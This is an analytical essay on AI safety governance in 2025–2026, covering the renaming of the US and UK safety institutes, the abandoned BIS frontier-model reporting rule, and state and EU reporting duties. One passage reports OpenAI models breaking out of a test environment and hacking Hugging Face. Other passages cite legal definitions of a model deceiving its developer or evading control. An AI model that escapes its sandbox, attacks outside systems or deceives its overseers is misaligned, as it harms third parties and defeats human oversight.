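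Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the US administration was targeting US AISI in its mass dismissals of new federal staff, and that nobody from the institute had been invited to Paris.

A sceptic may doubt that much was lost, since the Bletchley and Seoul texts were not binding, the institutes depended on companies' cooperation, and the permanent reporting rule was unfinished. The best reply is that these were first steps towards oversight, and that having a schedule helped. Ministers at Seoul had promised to work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Once that date passed and nobody set a new one, no government was under pressure to finish the work.

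This reply still assumes that the Paris summit would have produced thresholds if the politics had stayed the same, which is uncertain because France had broadened the agenda before the American election.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands, offers a more cautious version of the loss view. It concedes that outside evaluation of models has grown, but says governments' public emphasis has moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. On this account, the shift lowered the official priority of safety testing more than it reduced testing itself.

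### Continuity

The officials who renamed the two institutes, and some of the institutes' friends, thought the critics were paying too much attention to words.

1. The institutes' main job was to test advanced models for serious dangers to the public.
2. Their new mandates still include that job, and the testing is as voluntary as before.
3. Names and speeches are largely signals to voters, investors and trading partners.
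4. So the core of the work survived, and may even be safer if politicians who dislike the word "safety" can support it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed CAISI as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In his statement, included in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he credited support from both parties, industry and the public. ARI also pointed out that NIST had begun its work on AI evaluation during Trump's first term.

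Carson had a reason to be generous, because ARI had campaigned for Congress to make US AISI permanent, and a group in that position does better to congratulate the new management than to say the institute is finished. But he also said that lawmakers still had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority", which it did not yet have.

In Britain, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In his speech announcing the change, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he tried to satisfy two audiences. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", much as Sacks might have done, but a few sentences later he said that none of the economic benefits would be possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks of AI.

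The law firm Pinsent Masons took a similar view of Britain's refusal to sign in Paris. Its *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* suggested that this was "perhaps" more about "rhetoric and signals" than a major change of policy, because the government still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. Anthropic criticised the summit and in the same week told the UK government that it would "continue to work closely" with the renamed institute.

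Lutnick's position is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that he praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing as among the greatest in the world, and he later kept CAISI inside NIST. Writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao (2025) thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Carvao's view therefore falls somewhere between continuity and narrowing.

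Kyle's claim that the institute had "always" had these priorities does not match how its founder, Rishi Sunak, described it in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Sunak as saying it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. Kyle's defenders can answer that he was describing where the institute put most of its effort. He told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which does not rule out some work on those subjects.

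The reported dismissals at US AISI are a more practical difficulty, because the institute needs staff to carry out its mission and run tests, whatever the reason for the cuts. The dismissals may not have been aimed at safety work in particular. Axios noted that the government was cutting recently hired staff everywhere, and that most of US AISI's employees were recent hires because the institute was new.

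### Narrowing

For a fourth group, the trouble was the subjects that disappeared when "safety" became "security".

1. AI already harms people through discrimination, misinformation and invasion of privacy, and these are safety problems too.
2. The earlier programme covered such harms alongside catastrophic ones.
3. "Security" directs attention to criminals, hostile states and weapons, and away from the ordinary use of AI by employers, landlords and public bodies.
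4. No other institution with similar expertise and access clearly took over the abandoned subjects.
5. So the surviving programme is smaller than the original, even where the security work is excellent.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this case on the day Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gives his statement at length. He accepted that national security was "an essential duty of any government", but he was "deeply concerned" that the institute would no longer give any attention to bias. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes how AI can amplify social and political biases and lead to discrimination. Kyle cited the same report ten days later, but for its warning about the models themselves.

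Birtwistle also made a political argument, telling The Independent that inaction could turn the public against AI after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. If he was right, a government that wanted people to adopt AI quickly had its own reason to keep working on bias.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, thought the new definition was wrong. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), he argued that security and transparency support each other. He worried that if the government lost interest in the data behind AI models, only the largest internet platforms would make decisions about it.

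The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, doubted that even the security work would be good enough. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the military use of frontier models. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems "before they are ready", and she wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry. That concern was relevant to the government's new partnership with Anthropic.

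In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West respond to Vance's remark about "hand-wringing", in which he contrasted worrying about safety with building reliable power plants. They point out that engineers first developed safety methods for defence systems and critical infrastructure, where they had to show that equipment was reliable, robust and available when needed. On their account, Vance was wrong to contrast the two, because safety engineering is part of what makes a power plant reliable.

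*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that dropping bias and wider social harms took civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope and left the people AI affects with fewer ways to challenge it.

Signs of the same change appeared in the United States before CAISI existed. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* describes a new agreement for US AISI's research partners that dropped "AI fairness" and the labelling of synthetic content, and added a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

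Kyle answered that other people were doing the work. In his letter to the science committee, he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias, and his department's programme on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy). His answer has some merit, because a team that specialises in testing frontier models for weapons risks may not be the best one to investigate software that screens tenants.

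A scheme that encourages new solutions does not examine the leading models. As Kyle described them, neither programme dealt with misinformation. Birtwistle had already said it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address these harms elsewhere.

FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST's renamed AI consortium would have a task group on the "bias and limitations of generative tools", which seems to count against the narrowing view in the United States. But "bias" might now mean political slant more than discrimination against job applicants or tenants, and the group's title alone does not show which.

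### Where the four views part

Five questions divide these positions, and each position implies an answer to all of them.

| Disputed question | Correction | Loss | Continuity | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the old measures ever in force? | Yes, or near enough to impose real costs | Yes, or near enough to give real protection | Mostly not, apart from voluntary testing | Yes, including work on discrimination |
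| Did the institutes' work change? | Yes, towards demonstrable risks and industry's needs | Yes, they did less of it or did it less independently | Very little | Security testing went on, but work on bias and misinformation stopped |
| Does recasting a proposal keep its substance? | It keeps the part worth having | No, the outside check gets weaker | Yes | Only where the harm counts as a security threat |
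| Did the losses last? | Yes, because nobody needed the old measures back | Yes, or the replacements came late and weak | No | Security measures came back and the others did not |
| Did the change of framing cause the losses? | No, the measures failed on law and cost | Yes, it drove away their sponsors | There was little loss to explain | Yes, "security" set the limits of what survived |

Tasioulas and his colleagues do not fit any one of the four views. Like the correction camp, they welcomed the end of the old framing, but they would consider the change a success only if rules on work, rights and market power followed.

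The correction and loss views both depend on the old measures having been in force. If companies had barely begun to report to the government, Biden's order can hardly have "hamstrung" them, and Trump can hardly have removed a working safeguard. Both sides would then have to argue about what the measures would have done, which is much harder to establish.

The continuity and narrowing views are closer than they sound. Kyle and Birtwistle agreed that the institute would test for weapons and cyber risks and would not work on bias. They disagreed about whether bias had been part of the institute's core work. Its publication and staffing records can show how much it worked on bias before 2025, but not how much it should have.

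Some proposals may keep more of their substance than others when they are recast as security measures. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is the same test if it is called a security test instead of a safety test. An assessment of hiring software has no obvious security version, so it is more likely to disappear.

Whether the losses lasted is an especially awkward question for the correction view. In June 2026 Trump himself signed EO 14409, which created a voluntary framework for early government access to certain frontier models. Supporters of the 2025 changes can say that he was responding to demonstrated dangers and imposing no duty on anyone, while critics can say that he had gone back to something he should have kept.

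Framing's role is the hardest of the five to settle because so much changed at once. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes the shift to a "confluence" of technological, commercial and political forces, and notes that governments had already added innovation to the agenda at Seoul. *Position* likewise gives each of the changes "an independent cause", though they all pointed the same way. If that is right, the new language was partly a symptom of these forces, and some of the proposals might have lost their sponsors even if everyone had kept talking about safety.

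## Reporting to the US government: ended by the revocation, or never in force?

How much AI companies ever reported under Biden's order determines whether it "hamstrung" them, as Sacks said, or served as an outside check on them. The Commerce Department questioned some developers once, in early 2024, but it does not appear to have finished the rule that would have required them to report every quarter. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have had anything to report.

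### An instruction to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 of Biden's EO 14110 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies would have to report even if they had only shown an intent to develop a dual-use foundation model. Owners of computing clusters would have to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

The Commerce Department's power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act. President Obama delegated that power to the department in 2012, and the department passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers. Trump left that delegation in place when he revoked EO 14110.

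BIS used the power first for a one-off survey. It then proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on September 11.

### How the rule would have worked

The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone else located in the United States. Either of two activities would trigger a report:

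- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, building or otherwise coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

Biden's order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second, so BIS's proposed definition was slightly narrower. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for a separate survey.

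A company above either threshold would have gone through these steps:

1. On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, it emails BIS about any such activity in the past quarter or planned for the next six months.
2. BIS replies with detailed questions.
3. The company answers within 30 days. It has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. If it has nothing new to report, it confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop.

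The questions had to cover the company's current and planned training, how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept the weights secure. The company would have to hand over its red-team test results and describe what it had done about any problems. BIS was particularly interested in whether a model could copy itself, influence real or virtual events, find and exploit software flaws, or help non-state groups make biological weapons. It could also ask about anything else that affected safety, reliability or national security.

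Adding safeguards to a dangerous model would not have exempted it, because BIS defined dual-use models by what they could do if someone got around the safeguards. The answers would have stayed confidential under the Defense Production Act unless the president decided that secrecy harmed the national defence. The proposal would not have let BIS stop a training run or delay a release.

### A 29-day training run

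Suppose a cluster right at the threshold runs at 40% of its theoretical maximum, a realistic figure for a large training run. It then performs 0.4 × 10²⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁹, operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If the company plans to start training on July 1, it has to tell BIS on April 15, because the six-month window runs until October 15. If BIS sends its questions on April 20, the answers are due on May 20, six weeks before training begins. By then BIS would know about the company's plans and security, but nobody could test the model yet.

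The run passes 10²⁶ operations around July 30. The July 15 notification comes too early to include full test results, so BIS might not see them until mid-November, when answers are due for the round that starts on October 15. The company could have released the model by then.

The government might get no advance notice of a training run planned shortly before it began. A company that decided on April 20 to start training on May 1 would cross the threshold at the end of May and first report the run on July 15. Quarterly reports were better suited to following the industry than to checking a particular model before release.

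### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. In the Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey, and proposed that companies that had already answered in full should report only changes. At least some companies therefore seem to have reported, but BIS did not say in the notice how many or which ones.

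The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the rule, describes this exercise as a "pilot survey". So the reporting duty was in force for only one round of questions, and the quarterly system existed only as a proposal.

Few companies would have had to report at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. It wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train large models.

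By public estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with clearly more than 10²⁶ operations. It was released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Developers rarely publish these figures, so an earlier model may have passed that level. A training run of that size takes weeks and a lot of preparation, so if the rule had been in force, xAI would probably have had to report its plans while Biden was still in office.

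BIS expected compliance with the rule to take all new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. An agency has an interest in a low estimate, and this one leaves out less tangible burdens such as the risk of a leak. Mehra expected the order's requirements to be costly and to delay products, but conceded that specific dollar amounts were not readily available. Even at ten times BIS's estimate, the work would have been a small expense for a company that could afford 100,000 advanced chips.

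The reporting duty is therefore poor evidence that Biden's order held the industry back or that Trump removed a working safeguard. When Trump revoked the order, the government had only one set of confidential answers, about a year old. The revocation mostly took away future oversight, because the rule would have started to matter in 2025, as training runs passed the threshold.

### What became of the rule

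The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted public comments on its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), until October 11, 2024. BIS did not finish the rule in the roughly 14 weeks that remained of Biden's term. An automated tracker's entry for the proposal shows no matching final rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which runs to the end of June 2026, does not mention one.

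However, the proposal stayed on the Unified Agenda after Trump revoked the order. The Agenda is the government-wide list of rules that federal agencies are working on, and this one's identifier is RIN 0694-AJ55. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces BIS's entries from the spring 2025 edition, the Trump administration's first. The reporting rule was still listed there, under "Final Rule Stage", in September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation.

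The reporting rule may have stayed on the agenda only because nobody had taken it off, so its listing does not show that Trump's officials meant to finish it. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, warns that the agenda's plans are not final and the dates can change. In the same spring edition, BIS hoped to propose a replacement for Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export controls on AI chips, by August 2025, but JETRO was still waiting for the replacement in July 2026.

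By 2026 there was even less sign of activity. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for that fiscal year lists three main tasks for BIS: replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, setting up a process for copper tariffs, and loosening export controls on drones.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a trade law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, lists the Commerce Department's rules as short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn, and the reporting rule is not among them. But the firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so BIS may have kept the reporting rule on the full agenda or formally withdrawn it. A withdrawal would have been easy to miss because the agenda lists withdrawn rules under "completed" actions, together with those agencies have finished, according to the Congressional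 Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*.

Hostility to Biden's policies may not be the only reason for the neglect. Miller & Chevalier described BIS as "relatively inactive" for most of Trump's first 18 months, and mentioned high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Rules unrelated to AI safety also stalled.

The reporting rule was only a proposal and bound nobody, so BIS could drop it without announcing anything. BIS had already issued the AI Diffusion Rule when Trump took office, so in May 2025 it had to announce that it was rescinding that rule. A year later, it was still explaining to exporters which requirements applied.

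### A rule already about defence

BIS justified this rule almost entirely by the needs of the defence industry. If Biden's measures failed because of their safety language, this one should have had a better chance than most.

In the Federal Register notice, BIS noted that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, signal-interception equipment and cybersecurity software. It expected them to need dual-use foundation models to "remain internationally competitive", because other countries were building such models into their defences. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply these models, and whether it should stimulate their development.

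In its argument, BIS treated safety as a matter of reliability. It wanted to know how developers had tested their models because an unpredictable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident. It also wanted details of developers' cybersecurity, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on, and of dangerous capabilities, so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

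BIS made the same case to the public. The subtitle of its announcement mentioned "defense-relevant capabilities", and the announcement quoted Raimondo as saying the rule would help "bolster our national defense and safeguard our national security". Lutnick later continued CAISI's testing on similar grounds.

This did not help, perhaps because BIS had tied the rule to EO 14110, citing it in the opening summary and again as part of its legal authority. The order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and Republicans had promised to repeal it regardless of what its individual measures contained. The defence argument may also have failed to persuade because the Defense Production Act requires a connection to national defence. BIS therefore had little choice about making the argument, and an opponent could easily have taken it for a legal formality.

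On either explanation, the rule's association with Biden's programme mattered more than the reasons BIS gave for it. This is evidence against the idea that a proposal fell simply because officials had justified it on safety grounds. But the rule could still have lost its sponsor just because it belonged to a programme known for safety.

### The legal objection and the reply

Mehra objected that Biden's order stretched a law about supplying the armed forces to cover a demand for information. The proposed rule gives a fuller defence of the same power, so it is a better test of Mehra's argument.

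Mehra took a standard from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had based on a broadly worded procurement law. The court wanted a clear "nexus" between the order and the statute's purposes, and it was not enough that the order might do some good. Under Mehra's version for AI, a president would have to show a concrete link to defence capabilities, aim at specific and identifiable threats, and tie the measures to tangible defence needs.

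BIS could argue that it met the first two conditions. Its examples of aircraft and signals equipment linked the models to defence, and biological weapons and software exploits are specific threats. The third condition was harder to meet because BIS did not identify a shortage, or a product that the armed forces needed and could not get. It said only that the information would help the government decide whether to act.

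The best reply is that the government can't know whether there is a shortage until it asks. Congress seems to have accepted this when it gave the government power under the act to gather information for studies of what American industry can do for the national defence. BIS had used that power for years to survey other industries, and the White House budget office had already approved the general form of those surveys.

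That reply is stronger for the January 2024 survey than for the permanent rule. BIS's usual surveys ask about employment, finances, production and supply chains, plus a few questions specific to an industry. Quarterly reports with no end date, covering red-team results and the security of model weights, go well beyond that. A court might have upheld questions about how many companies were training large models but doubted questions about how those models behaved.

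Mehra was open to placing demands on AI companies. One of the brief's examples of a lawful measure is requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. That would require much more of a company than answering a questionnaire, so the dispute was mainly about the rule's purpose. BIS could probably have answered part of the objection by focusing the rule more narrowly on foreign threats.

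### Stranded or dormant?

The rule clearly lost its sponsor. The White House dropped it on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department kept the legal power to continue, but only an entry in the agenda suggests that it wanted to under Lutnick.

No other federal sponsor took over the BIS rule in 2025. Some American states and the European Union put reporting duties into their own laws, and members of Congress returned to the subject of federal oversight in 2026, but none of them took up the BIS rule.

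There is no sign that anyone rejected the rule on its merits. The officials who reviewed Biden's AI measures under EO 14179 may have considered it, but they did not have to publish their findings. BIS could have used the survey answers and public comments it had to explain why quarterly reports were unnecessary or too expensive, but it seems never to have done so. Sacks complained about the order in general.

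In September 2025 the rule was still dormant, meaning that BIS could have resumed it. To finish it, BIS would have had to remove the references to EO 14110 and rely on the Defense Production Act alone, which Congress has to renew periodically. A new survey would have been simpler, since BIS's existing regulations provide for surveys of the defence industry, and the Department of Commerce still listed such surveys among the bureau's functions in its 2026 priorities.

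The rule was therefore dormant on paper in 2025, but "stranded" better describes what happened to it. For most of that year, the only sign that it had a sponsor was an entry in a list. The January 2024 survey was not stranded, because BIS had already carried it out.

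## Reporting duties that moved to US states and the European Union

Several governments now collect some of the information that the BIS rule would have collected, though none copied the rule itself. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025. Together, these laws cover most of what BIS wanted to know about testing and security. Only the EU requires anything like early notice of a training run, and neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires the reporting on large computing clusters that BIS had proposed.

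### One template, three states

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill to January 7, 2025, almost two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The state Assembly added the reporting duties later by amendment, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, so only those duties could have been a response to the revocation. The analysis also lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

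California would probably have legislated on AI whoever was president, but inaction in Washington gave it more reason to. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the state as stepping into a "vacuum" left by a stalled federal debate. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Illinois governor JB Pritzker saying, when he signed his state's law, that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation".

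New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three states' laws.

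All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by computation and switched to revenue in the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties.

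A large developer must publish and follow a framework for defining and assessing catastrophic risk, reducing that risk before it releases a model, protecting unreleased weights, and responding to incidents. In a transparency report published before each release, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. California and Illinois require summaries, normally every quarter, of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

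These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. These are close to the three threats in EO 14110.

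Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

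The states differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
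| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main addition Illinois makes to the template is an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor who has expertise in frontier safety and no financial stake in the company, and it cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors seldom know much about AI safety and safety researchers seldom have experience with formal audits.

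Opinion is divided on whether these reporting duties are enough. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

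### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, so it did not take these duties over from Washington. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and must publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

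The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they will often know this before the run starts. The cluster in the earlier example, which needed 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, would pass the EU's threshold on the third day.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally before release, a report on each model with systemic risk. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five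 for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike the American state laws, the Act counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

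The European Commission also turned towards simplification in November 2025, when it proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the AI part in May 2026. The deal delays the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, until December 2027, but keeps the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models. This roughly fits the narrowing view, since the rules on everyday harms were delayed while those on the most capable models went ahead.

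### What nobody collects now

The next table compares these duties with Biden's order and the BIS rule.

| Information | Biden's order and the BIS rule | The three states | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of training runs | Every quarter, covering the next six months | None | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| Test results | Red-team results, in confidence | Published summaries of risk assessments | Documentation for the AI Office; under the code, a report on each model |
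| Security of model weights | Detailed answers to BIS's questions | A description in the published framework | A legal duty to secure the model; under the code, a description of the measures |
| Large computing clusters | Location and computing power | Nothing | Nothing under the AI Act |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Within 15 days or 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the code |

The clearest loss is reporting on computing clusters. A separate EU energy law requires larger data centres to report their location and electricity use, but not how much AI training they could support, and it applies only to sites in Europe. BIS also wanted to know who owned and held each model's weights, whereas the Illinois disclosure statement covers who owns the company.

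Advance notice is only partly lost, but the loss matters for the US government, which has no right to see what a company reports to the EU. The EU's duties also apply to models placed on the European market, so a model a developer keeps for its own researchers can fall outside them. California's summaries of internal risks cover some of that gap, but they describe models that already exist.

The newer laws are stricter about reporting incidents than the BIS rule would have been. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, an accident in late July could have gone unreported until October.

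### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and a dozen co-authors, is the fullest account so far of how California's SB 53 should work. The study describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

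The law is weaker on checking. According to the study, California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It must also decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks have to be, and how to sort incoming incident reports. The study nonetheless calls the law "a critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have already followed it. One author now works for the state office that receives the reports and another works for Anthropic, so they know the subject well but may be too close to it.

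The law's first serious test was in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider this a reportable incident. This follows from the law's definition, in which three of the four kinds of incident require injury, death or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53, thinks Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed the first and signed the second. The EU's code, which has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, comes closer to covering such an event.

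The second problem was whether OpenAI had kept its own commitments. In May it published the framework that SB 53 requires, and said it would place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released models without assigning any tiers and so broke the law at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, name the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess the later models under an older internal framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI told the reporters it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

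The accusation is a campaign group's claim, not a ruling, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. Still, nobody outside the government could have made this accusation under the BIS rule, because the companies' answers would have been confidential. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, also pointed out that companies have to follow rules they choose themselves, so the safest course for a cautious lawyer is to promise very little.

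California has begun to change course. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the much tougher rules his administration recommended on November 18. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing both during training and before release, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Most of these measures would require legislation.

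Two of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations had previously worked on federal AI policy. Rob Reich had been a senior adviser to US AISI, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office.

### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state laws of this kind before California had passed one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Later that year, an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed.

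Trump then acted alone through EO 14365, signed in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found "onerous". He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Eleven months after revoking Biden's order, Trump was thus open to federal reporting, so long as it replaced what the states required. The official reason was now uniformity, and the attorney general repeated Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Department of Justice memo that created the task force.

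The order did not displace any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, that can happen only after Commerce refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department goes to court, and a judge grants an injunction.

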